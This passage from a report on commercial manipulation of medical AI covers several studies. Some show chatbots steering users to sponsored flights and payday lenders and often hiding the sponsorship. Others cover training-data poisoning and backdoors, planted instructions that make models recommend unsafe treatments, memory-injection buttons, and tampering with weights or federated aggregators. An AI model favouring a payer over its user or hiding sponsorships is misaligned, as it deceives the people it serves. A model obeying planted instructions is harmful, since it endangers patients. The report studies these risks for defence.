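Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would follow a mild commercial suggestion at the user's expense in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not order them to. Each user asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much.

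Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Rewording the suggestion made no significant difference. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

In other tests, users asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Many models brought up the sponsored alternative anyway, and about 65 percent of the time they didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, failed to disclose the sponsorship nearly every time it mentioned a sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, so fact-checking would not have flagged these answers.

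Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to the results:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c₁ − c₂) / w + γ × r × c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The term α measures a model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β its sensitivity to what the user can afford, and γ its sensitivity to the site's earnings. Most models had a high α and responded to the user's wealth, but they responded inconsistently to the commission. An operator therefore wouldn't need to tell a model how much a sponsor pays, and the model's instructions might contain no record of the payment.

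*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. It also tested four short requests that a user could add to the question. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
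| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The user's request for a comparison table worked better than an instruction from the operator. GPT-4o's rate fell from 45 to 26 percent when the system prompt told it to act only in the customer's interest, and to zero when the user asked for a table.

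The exact rates depend on how researchers score the answers. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same replies from the open-weight models, and the rate without any added request ranged from 47 to 71 percent depending on the judge. With the table request, it stayed below 2 percent for all three judges.

This remedy may not work as well for drugs. The successful request also told the model to choose by price, and the prices were already in the conversation. A doctor comparing blood-pressure pills needs to know about benefits, side effects and the patient's other illnesses, and would rely on the same tool for that information. A biased tool could leave the cheap generic out of the table.

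Both teams also tested a harmful product by telling the models to promote payday lenders, which charge very high rates for short loans, to a user in serious financial trouble. Wu and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, while every other model they tested did so at least 60 percent of the time. In the replication, the ten open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

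Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named a lender or this type of loan, even if it warned against it. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the rate by less than 2 percent, though 30 is too few for that precision. They didn't try the table request on the loans, and argue that it wouldn't help because people in financial distress are in no position to compare offers. The same may be true of a frightened patient asking a chatbot about treatment.

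The developers have replaced many of these models, so the individual rates are out of date. Recommending flights is also very different from recommending prescriptions. The section on testing describes an experiment with covert drug recommendations. Still, the flight results show that a mild suggestion in the system prompt can be enough to make a model favour a sponsor.

### Who pays for medical chatbots in 2026

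OpenEvidence, which searches medical literature and answers doctors' questions, is free for American clinicians because drug and device companies advertise on it. About 65 percent of US doctors used it in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to an NBC News report cited in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. A doctor analysing 90 million of its queries says that in about 60 percent of searches, users ask what to do for a particular kind of patient (Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026)). Advertisers can therefore reach doctors as they choose a treatment.

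Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, an investment-research report, estimates that OpenEvidence's revenue had reached an annual rate of $150 million by November 2025. It also estimates that advertisers pay $70 to more than $150 per thousand views, or roughly 7 to 15 cents per view. By comparison, Purdue paid Practice Fusion less than half a cent per alert.

An operator that earns this much from lawful advertising would be foolish to risk it for a secret $1 million deal. But if it depends on a few large advertisers, it may hesitate to upset them, and they could benefit without asking for a favourable answer. This danger is hypothetical. OpenEvidence and Practice Fusion both used drug companies' money to fund free products, but that similarity isn't evidence that OpenEvidence has sold influence over its answers.

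OpenEvidence says that advertisers can't influence its answers and that the systems for answers and adverts are "fully unconnected". It also says it labels adverts clearly and vets advertisers. In MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026), its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said that the advert appears for a few seconds while the software prepares an answer, then disappears. This keeps the advert out of the text a doctor reads, and the revenue pays for a service that small practices might not otherwise afford.

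Critics have reasons to want more than a promise. The August 2024 version of OpenEvidence's advertising policy also allows "native advertisements", which usually means adverts made to resemble the content around them, and the company can change the policy at any time. MedCity News reports that the company can use data about the topics a doctor looks up to tailor adverts to that doctor's specialty and interests. Tailoring adverts this way need not affect the answers doctors get, but an outsider can't confirm that the answers are unaffected.

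On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital could connect the tool to its patient-record system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). A hospital that accepts would have an advertising-funded company's software inside its patient-record system, the same kind of system in which Practice Fusion's alert appeared. The hospital should ask whether adverts will appear there and whether the contract lets it inspect the tool's instructions. Other suppliers of clinical evidence, such as DynaMed, sell to health systems, so they depend less on drug advertising.

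The general chatbots that patients use now carry advertising too. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended adverts to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. When it announced the test, OpenAI said that adverts would be labelled, would not influence answers and would not appear near health topics. If OpenAI does keep adverts away from health topics, a drug maker can't buy a place beside a patient's question about symptoms.

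Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that conversation makes this kind of advertising riskier than a banner ad. It cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. The trials don't show that any company has used its chatbot to persuade people on an advertiser's behalf.

Honest labels may also cost an operator money. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which users trusted the AI less when it disclosed an advert for a product they were looking for, because it seemed less neutral. A company that wants to keep users' trust could keep adverts well away from answers or make the labels harder to notice.

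### Where advertising becomes a kickback

Drug companies may advertise to doctors, and a labelled advert beside an answer is not in itself a kickback. The Anti-Kickback Statute applies when the payment buys a recommendation or an order. In 2014 an internal email at Practice Fusion warned that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advert did not.

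In its statement, the U.S. Department of Justice criticised the pain alert because the companies had justified its price by the extra prescriptions they expected, the marketing department had paid for it and helped design it, and it departed from medical guidelines. A lawyer who represents whistleblowers adds in ICD10monitor that such alerts, unlike adverts, conceal who paid for them.

Disclosure alone may not make a paid recommendation legal. If a drug maker pays a vendor to have the vendor's tool recommend a pill, the maker has still bought the recommendation, even if a label discloses the payment to the doctor. The table applies the statute and the Practice Fusion case to four possible arrangements. The last column is an interpretation and isn't based on any court ruling on chatbots.

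| Arrangement | What the drug maker buys | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled banner while the answer loads | Space for its own message | Ordinary advertising |
| An advert that looks like part of the answer | Its own message, in a form readers may mistake for the tool's advice | Risk of deception, depending on the label |
| A higher place for its drug in the answer, with a label | The tool's recommendation | Kickback risk if a federal programme pays for the drug |
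| The same, without a label | The tool's recommendation, and concealment of the payment | Closest to Practice Fusion |

The kickback law doesn't cover products that federal programmes never pay for, such as many supplements and cosmetic treatments. For those products, the main federal limit is the ban on deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 complaint in which the commission objected to rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. A clear label may be enough for products outside the kickback law.

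In all of these arrangements, a company pays the operator, which leaves a contract or an invoice that an investigator can ask for. A drug maker can instead influence a tool's answers without dealing with the operator, by paying for the articles the tool uses.

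## Companies that shape what models read

Drug and device companies pay for much of the research on their own products, and they influenced the medical literature long before language models learned from it. Some hire ghostwriters to draft articles that academics then sign. Some publish the trials that went well and withhold the others, or pay the specialists who write treatment guidelines. The resulting articles reach AI tools even if the companies never touch the tools themselves.

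### How money affects the literature

In 2001 a psychiatry journal published an article on a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in adolescents, which described the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Documents from later lawsuits show that a hired medical writer drafted the article, and that in 1998 the manufacturer's staff thought it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug's benefit was unproven. In 2012 the manufacturer, by then called GlaxoSmithKline, pleaded guilty to charges that included misbranding Paxil, and paid $3 billion to settle cases over several drugs. The Justice Department alleged that the company had helped to prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial. The company admitted the misbranding, but the claim that it had a part in the article rests on the allegation and the documents. Independent researchers reanalysed the trial's data in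 2015 and found that Paxil worked no better than a placebo and caused more harm. A tool that searches the psychiatric literature today can find both the 2001 article and the reanalysis.

Payments to guideline authors are common and mostly legal. Mitchell, Basch and Dusetzina (2016) looked up 125 authors of leading American cancer guidelines and found that 84 percent had received general payments from industry, such as consulting fees, meals and travel. These averaged about $10,000. The payments don't prove that anyone changed a recommendation, but a single change could affect many of the answers that medical AI gives.

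Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is the best summary of how funding relates to results. It reviews 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

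| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 60 percent of independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 percent of sponsored studies did too. The interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion. The last row matters most for software that summarises articles, because it means sponsored studies more often draw conclusions that their own data don't support.

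Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment), so a tool that filtered studies by those checks would keep most of the slanted ones. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, since companies have reason to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed, but Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain.

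Sponsors also do well in the most cited trials. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 80 percent of the 106 with mixed funding. A search tool that ranks articles partly by citations will tend to put such trials near the top.

### What an accurate summary inherits

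These articles reach a model by two routes. In training, a developer collects enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model's weights to predict it. A claim that recurs in many documents has more influence than a claim in one. In retrieval, the tool turns a doctor's question into a search, ranks the matching passages and gives the top few to the model, which writes an answer from them. A single article is a tiny part of the training data, but it may be one of only five or ten that the model uses for an answer.

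Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, counted medical terms in the Pile, a public collection of text that developers have used to train language models. Their supplement shows that most mentions came from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical articles and abstracts. They class PubMed as "stable", meaning that an anonymous user can't easily add false material. That test is reasonable for judging the danger from vandals, but it doesn't account for a drug company that funds a real trial, hires a writer and gets the article through peer review.

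A model can summarise the medical literature accurately and still inherit a large bias from selective publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the trials that the manufacturers had registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 percent, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and 3 appeared as negative or doubtful. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials seemed to have succeeded. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the bias came from the companies and how much from the journals.

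A model that read every one of those articles correctly would also have reported that nearly all the trials succeeded, and cited real papers in support. This can happen without any attack on the model. The answer would count as correct on a benchmark based on the same journals.

Models may also make the problem worse. Spin is wording that makes a trial's results sound better than they are, and it often appears in the abstract. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) tested 22 language models on abstracts of cancer trials and found all of them more susceptible to spin than human experts. The models also repeated some of the spin in the plain-language summaries they wrote. But they could generally recognise spin when asked, and suitable instructions reduced its effect on their answers. An operator can therefore use instructions to correct for some slanted wording, but not for an unpublished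 trial, because the model can't find its results.

### Planting false articles in training data

Alber and colleagues studied how much false material it takes to corrupt a medical model. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appeared more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5 percent of its documents, according to TechSpot. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 5,000 fake articles with harmful advice on each of ten topics per field, and kept the remaining topics as controls. The 50,000 articles for each field cost less than $100.

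The team then trained its own models with 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Fake articles made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the training text. People reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote and found more harmful content from the poisoned models than from a clean one. TechSpot reports that the harm spread to medical subjects the fake articles hadn't targeted.

The researchers next tested a smaller dose of misinformation, using false claims about vaccines. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. This 0.001 percent, the study's best-known figure, took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers were wrong at this dose, but that includes errors a clean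 model would also make, so the increase is the more useful figure. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

Five common medical benchmarks failed to distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones, which is a warning for hospitals that rely on such scores. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because models this small probably do little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall. The benchmarks also cover all of medicine, while the attacks concentrated on a few topics.

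### The knowledge-graph check

Alber and colleagues also built a defence. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in a fixed form, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. Theirs had 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 facts. The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a model's answer and puts them in the same form.
2. A smaller program looks for the closest matching concepts and relations in the graph.
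3. If the graph doesn't contain the claim, the check flags the passage as possibly harmful.

The method caught 91.9 percent of harmful passages. About 80 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful, which gives an F1 score (an average of those two rates) of 85.7 percent. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says the method works in near real time.

The supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1 percent. Together, these numbers imply that roughly 70 percent of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56 percent of the harmless ones. Harmful answers should be much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the check would catch about 9 of them but also flag around 560 harmless ones, so doctors would soon ignore it.

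The check can also miss commercial manipulation. In the blood-pressure example, the branded pill does treat high blood pressure, so the graph would contain that claim and the check would pass it. The answer misleads by leaving out the cheaper drug that works equally well. The researchers' graph also came from PubMed articles, so it might include a false claim if enough published papers supported it.

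### What a real attack would have to overcome

The experiment put the fake articles straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them where a developer would collect them, and hope that the developer's filters didn't remove them as duplicates or junk. The researchers had good reason not to try this on the public internet, but the $5 therefore covers only the cost of writing the articles.

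The models also lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team tried three remedies on poisoned models: an instruction to follow good medical evidence, retrieval of PubMed abstracts, and extra training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content. According to the supplement, results may differ for models trained to follow instructions or to use retrieved text, as nearly all commercial models are. The researchers poisoned only models they had trained themselves, although NYU Langone's summary suggests that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2.

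The fake articles were designed to hurt patients, for instance by hiding a treatment's risks, not to sell anything. A company would usually want a subtler change, such as making a model prefer one safe drug to another. Whether 2,000 articles could do that is still an open question.

### The 250-document backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested whether it takes more poisoned data to attack a larger model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish.

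Most earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues found that the attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, about a sixth of Alber's smallest dose.

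The success of two other triggers depended on the number of poisoned examples in the same way. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, which the team introduced through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), made Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

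Taken together, the two studies don't show that 250 articles could make any model recommend a drug. The backdoor study used a made-up trigger that appears nowhere in the clean data, so the model could learn about it only from the poisoned documents. A common drug, however, appears in thousands of honest documents that contradict the false ones. To influence doctors, a company would need a trigger that they already type, such as the name of a disease, and its articles would have to compete with those honest documents. The number of articles needed might well grow with the size of the training data, as Alber and colleagues assumed.

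Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give commercial models, and they note that more complicated behaviours might need more examples. Their largest model is far smaller than today's leading ones, so the number of examples needed may not stay constant as models grow.

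### Attempts on live chatbots

The closest thing to a live test of source seeding in medicine is an experiment by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, who invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer reviewed) about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a rare condition, Google's Gemini was explaining its cause and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted.

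The preprints thanked a professor at the Starship Enterprise and stated that the whole paper was made up. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India still cited them in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the article. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the chatbots more confident. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested allergies and other real conditions, and reached bixonimania after ruling those out.

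She designed the experiment to show how training data works, but only weeks or months passed between the posts and the answers, so at least some of the chatbots probably found the material by searching the web. The invented name also let four documents dominate the results, because nobody else had written about bixonimania. Four documents about high blood pressure would have been hard to find among all the other results.

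BBC reporter Thomas Germain got an even quicker result when he published an article on his own website naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A reporter at another outlet published a rival claim, but it didn't displace his. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his version probably won because several other pages, including his own BBC story debunking it, had repeated it. He also said he had found AI reviews of a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online. He didn't name the company in the interview, so this remains an allegation, but it is the closest example here to a real commercial case in health.

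Faking a study may be worth the effort for a company. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When a well-known brand and nine invented ones had identical descriptions, the models chose the known brand in all 670 trials. Chu and Hou then compared the known brand with one invented rival and added persuasive language to the rival's description.

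| Language in the rival's description | How often the models chose the rival |
|---|---|
| None | About 4% |
| Clinical evidence or expert authority, including made-up trials | 73% |
| Praise from users | 51% |
| Limited stock | 12% |

Claims of authority helped the rival as much as an extra 0.17 stars in its rating or a 15 percent price cut. The effect varied a good deal between models. Claude Sonnet chose the rival in 55 percent of trials with moderate claims but in only 9 percent with aggressive ones, while GPT-4o-mini chose it more often as the claims got stronger.

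The advantage mostly disappeared when every invented brand made such claims, and the models went back to recommending the known brand 94 percent of the time. But a brand that made no claims while its competitors did received no recommendations at all. If medicines worked the same way, companies that would rather not exaggerate might feel they had to. Medicines may well not work the same way, because models know a great deal about real drugs from their training and very little about invented face creams. Chu and Hou also gave the models the descriptions directly, whereas a company would first have to get its page into the search results.

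*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) also tests only what happens after planted text reaches a model. In 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models, the researchers inserted text that told the model to recommend an unsafe treatment. The attack succeeded in 94.4 percent of trials, and in 91.7 percent of the most dangerous scenarios, which included giving thalidomide in pregnancy. The study is good evidence that models will follow planted instructions they receive, but it doesn't measure how often a drug maker could get such instructions into a doctor's or a patient's conversation.

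### Planting recommendations in an assistant's memory

Many assistants now remember a user's preferences between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the company may appear in answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. In this report's terms, this is prompt injection, although it has the same aim as source seeding.

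Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, and some offered health advice or services. Tools for building the buttons are free, and their makers advertise them as a way to get a website cited by AI.

Microsoft's findings are the best evidence that ordinary companies already try to manipulate AI recommendations, because they come from real email traffic. They are much weaker evidence that the attempts succeed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports in its own Copilot. It counted requests but didn't measure how many users clicked or whether anyone received worse medical advice. None of the health companies it describes is a drug maker.

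### Why a company would rather publish than poison

Publishing and poisoning overlap, since a false article on a public website can end up in both training data and search results. In practice, they differ in whether the material could hold up under careful reading. In the comparison below, source seeding means publishing real articles and web pages that put a product in a good light, and poisoning means planting false documents for a model to learn from. The entries on legal risk are an interpretation.

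| | Poisoning training data | Source seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few dollars for the text, plus the unknown cost of getting it past a developer's filters | Up to millions for a trial, but the company often pays for that anyway |
| Delay | Until a developer trains and releases a new model | As little as a day for a web page, longer for a journal article |
| Certainty of effect | Low, because later training may undo it and honest sources compete with it | Higher where few sources exist, and the company can check by asking the tool |
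| Legal risk | High if anyone finds out, since planted falsehoods are evidence of intent | Low for accurate articles, higher for false claims or hidden payments |

The cost row is misleading unless the reader accounts for what the company would have spent anyway. A drug maker runs trials to get its product approved, and it pays for reviews and conference papers to persuade doctors. When a model uses that material, the company gains extra influence at almost no added cost. A poisoning campaign would be a new expense, however small, with no other use.

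Marketers can also get faster and clearer feedback than poisoners. They can publish an article, ask a chatbot the same question every week and adjust their approach. A poisoner may wait a year for the next model and still be unable to tell whether the poisoned documents had any effect.

The Paxil case shows that publishing a misleading article carries its own legal risks. A company can avoid most of them by publishing articles that are accurate but one-sided. Exposure of a poisoning scheme, by contrast, could cost the company far more than it would earn from a few extra prescriptions. Paying the operator, as Purdue did, is more certain to work than either method, but it leaves a record of the payment.

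Poisoning makes more sense in a few hypothetical situations. One is a specialist model that a hospital or vendor fine-tunes on a few thousand examples. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests suggest that a small number of bad examples could matter there. A company might slip them into a free set of questions and answers presented as educational, and an employee with access to the data could add them more easily. Another situation is a rare disease with so little literature that a few dozen documents would make up most of what a model learns about it. Drugs for rare diseases can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so a handful of extra patients would make the effort profitable.

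The last is a tool that doesn't search at all, or one whose operator has barred company-sponsored articles from its search results. A company could then influence the answers only through what the model learned in training. Ordinary published articles might still be enough, because barring them from search results doesn't remove them from the training data.

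## Insiders, suppliers, patients and criminals

Hospitals, insurers and drug companies can usually get the answers they want from an AI tool through its settings, a payment or a publication. Much of the security research on medical AI instead concerns disloyal employees, suppliers who tamper with models, patients who trick chatbots, criminal gangs and hostile governments. Experiments show that several of these could manipulate a model, but it is often much less clear what they would earn from it, and hardly any cases are on record.

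### Employees with access to the data

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the insider threat. It reviews 41 security studies and uses them to construct eight scenarios, five of which involve an attack by an insider. The insider, such as a radiology technician, can add or change data during ordinary work but has no access to the model's code. In one scenario, about 250 doctored images in a training set of a million make a model miss pneumonia in one group of patients.

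Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a medical model, regardless of the size of its training set, and that such attacks typically succeed at least 60 percent of the time. They estimate that detecting an attack would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years.

All eight scenarios are hypothetical. When an interviewer for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) asked Abtahi whether he was suggesting that such manipulation is happening now, he said no. He and his co-authors expressed medium confidence in five scenarios and low confidence in the other three.

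The preprint *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025) lists four possible motives: harming particular groups of patients, sabotaging an institution, undermining a rival and ideology. The later version adds a fifth, personal gain. An assessor who starts from financial motives will find little in the pneumonia scenario, because the technician earns nothing when the model misses a case unless somebody pays for the misses, and it is hard to think who would.

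Their scenario about operating-room software makes more financial sense. Somebody gives the software false feedback until it favours certain surgeons, who can then perform more operations. But a surgeon who wants better slots can lobby whoever runs the schedule, or exaggerate how urgent a case is, without knowing anything about machine learning.

### Hiring fake patients

In one scenario, which needs no employee, an organiser pays 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI scribes write the false histories into the records, and the health system later trains its other models on those records. Abtahi and colleagues put the cost at $50,000 to $200,000 in their table and at $20,000 to $200,000 in their text, where they assume a fee of $100 to $400 per person. They suggest an insurer, a drug company, a competitor or an ideological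 group might pay for it.

Even the highest figure is far below the $959,700 that Purdue paid Practice Fusion, but it covers only the recruits' fees. Somebody also has to pay for the medical visits, and the money is wasted if the health system never trains a model on its own notes.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem. If each recruit independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that all 200 kept quiet would be about 13 percent. With 500 recruits, it would be below 1 percent.

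Abtahi and colleagues argue that fraud checks might miss the scheme because the visits are real and nobody submits a false claim. The second point is doubtful if an insurer pays for the visits. Nobody needs treatment for invented symptoms, so the organiser might well be liable for causing false claims. An insurer or a drug company would be taking this risk for an uncertain effect more than a year later, even though it could change a cut-off or pay a software vendor instead.

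### How far the experiments support the numbers

The estimate of 100 to 500 examples comes from laboratory tests, few of which used clinical data. Most of the image results come from everyday photographs, and the results for scheduling software come from simulations. Abtahi and colleagues' table cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a type of image model that researchers introduced two years later. An appendix lists further studies.

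Souly and colleagues provide the best support for the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work in their main experiment, and none of their tests involved a clinical task. Abtahi and colleagues also exceed their own range in two scenarios, one assuming up to 1,000 altered transplant records and the other up to 2,000 poisoned examples at a model supplier.

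In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a closer test of clinical tasks, researchers fine-tuned models on notes from 1,000 hospital stays. GPT-4o recommended an MRI scan for about 46 percent of test patients after training on clean answers, and for 97 percent after training on poisoned ones. Its scores on three medical benchmarks changed little.

The effect grew as the researchers raised the share of poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75 percent, or roughly 750 examples. The researchers concluded that complex medical tasks need a higher concentration of poison than general ones. This doesn't refute the lower estimate, because the models had begun to change well before that point. The training set was also a fixed size, so the share and number of poisoned examples rose together and their effects can't be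 separated.

The estimate is therefore plausible for small fine-tuned models, but these experiments don't show that 250 images among a million would make a working hospital model miss pneumonia in one group of patients.

The detection times are supported by even less evidence. Abtahi and colleagues describe them as expert judgement, and their estimates range from three months for the scheduling software to five years for organ transplants. Nobody seems to have caught such an attack in a hospital, so there is no record of how long detection takes.

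### Suppliers that alter the model

A supplier can change the model itself. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) implanted false medical facts in language models by changing about 1.1 percent of the weights. They tested 1,025 such facts and found that the altered models preferred the false statement even when the question was reworded, while a standard measure of general language ability didn't change. In another test, an altered Llama 3 answered 36 percent of questions based on the American medical licensing exam differently from the unaltered model, though a different answer isn't always wrong.

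The attacker must be able to alter the model file. Han and colleagues point out that research groups download open models, adapt them and upload the results for others to use. Hospitals have a reason to choose such models, because running them on their own computers keeps patients' data private.

A vendor that hosts its own tool does not need to tamper with the model's weights, since it can add a line to the system prompt. Weight tampering is more useful to a supplier that loses control of the model once the hospital downloads it. But the altered file stays with the hospital as evidence, and anyone with a clean copy can compare the two.

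Han and colleagues suggest that a drug company could profit if a model named beta-blockers as the only first-choice treatment for high blood pressure. Most beta-blockers are cheap generics that many companies make, so a company that paid to manipulate the model would share a small gain with its competitors. Promoting a single expensive brand would make more sense.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) describes a more convincing commercial motive. The paper concerns federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data, and a coordinator, often a cloud company, combines the results. In the paper's scenario, a dishonest coordinator works with an outside vendor. Just before releasing the finished model, the coordinator trains it to insert an advertisement for a particular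 clinic when a user asks for a clinic.

The advertisement appeared nearly every time, and answers to other questions were almost as good as before. The coordinator never saw the hospitals' records, but it could reconstruct enough of them from the updates they sent. This gave it a large advantage over an outsider. In a preliminary test that used public medical data instead of the hospitals' own, the advertisement appeared only 32 percent of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 5.8 out of 10.

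This attack is more plausible than most because patients already ask chatbots to suggest a clinic, so the attacker doesn't need an artificial trigger. The coordinator also has a reason to alter the weights: once the hospitals run the model themselves, it cannot control the model's instructions, and changing the weights is its best remaining way to influence the answers.

But the clinic earns nothing unless patients see its name, so a hospital could find the advertisement by asking the model to recommend a clinic. Investigators would then trace the payment to the coordinator, and it would probably count as a kickback if the clinic treats Medicare patients. A large cloud company would risk a great deal for some referral fees, though a small company with few other customers might be more willing to take that risk. The technique is experimental, and the dishonest coordinator is hypothetical.

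Data suppliers also have access. Chang and colleagues think that researchers who build datasets and base models may be in the best position to compromise the tools that others build with them. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that researchers know less about how practical this would be. In either case, someone would still have to give the supplier enough incentive to corrupt the data or models.

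### Patients who want drugs, sick notes or insurance money

Most patients can influence a medical model only through what they tell it. That may be enough to manipulate the model when it has no test result or earlier record to compare with their story.

Drug-seeking is the most obvious motive. In Utah, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. Mindgard, which sells AI security tools, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026 by giving it false regulatory updates. The chatbot then tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

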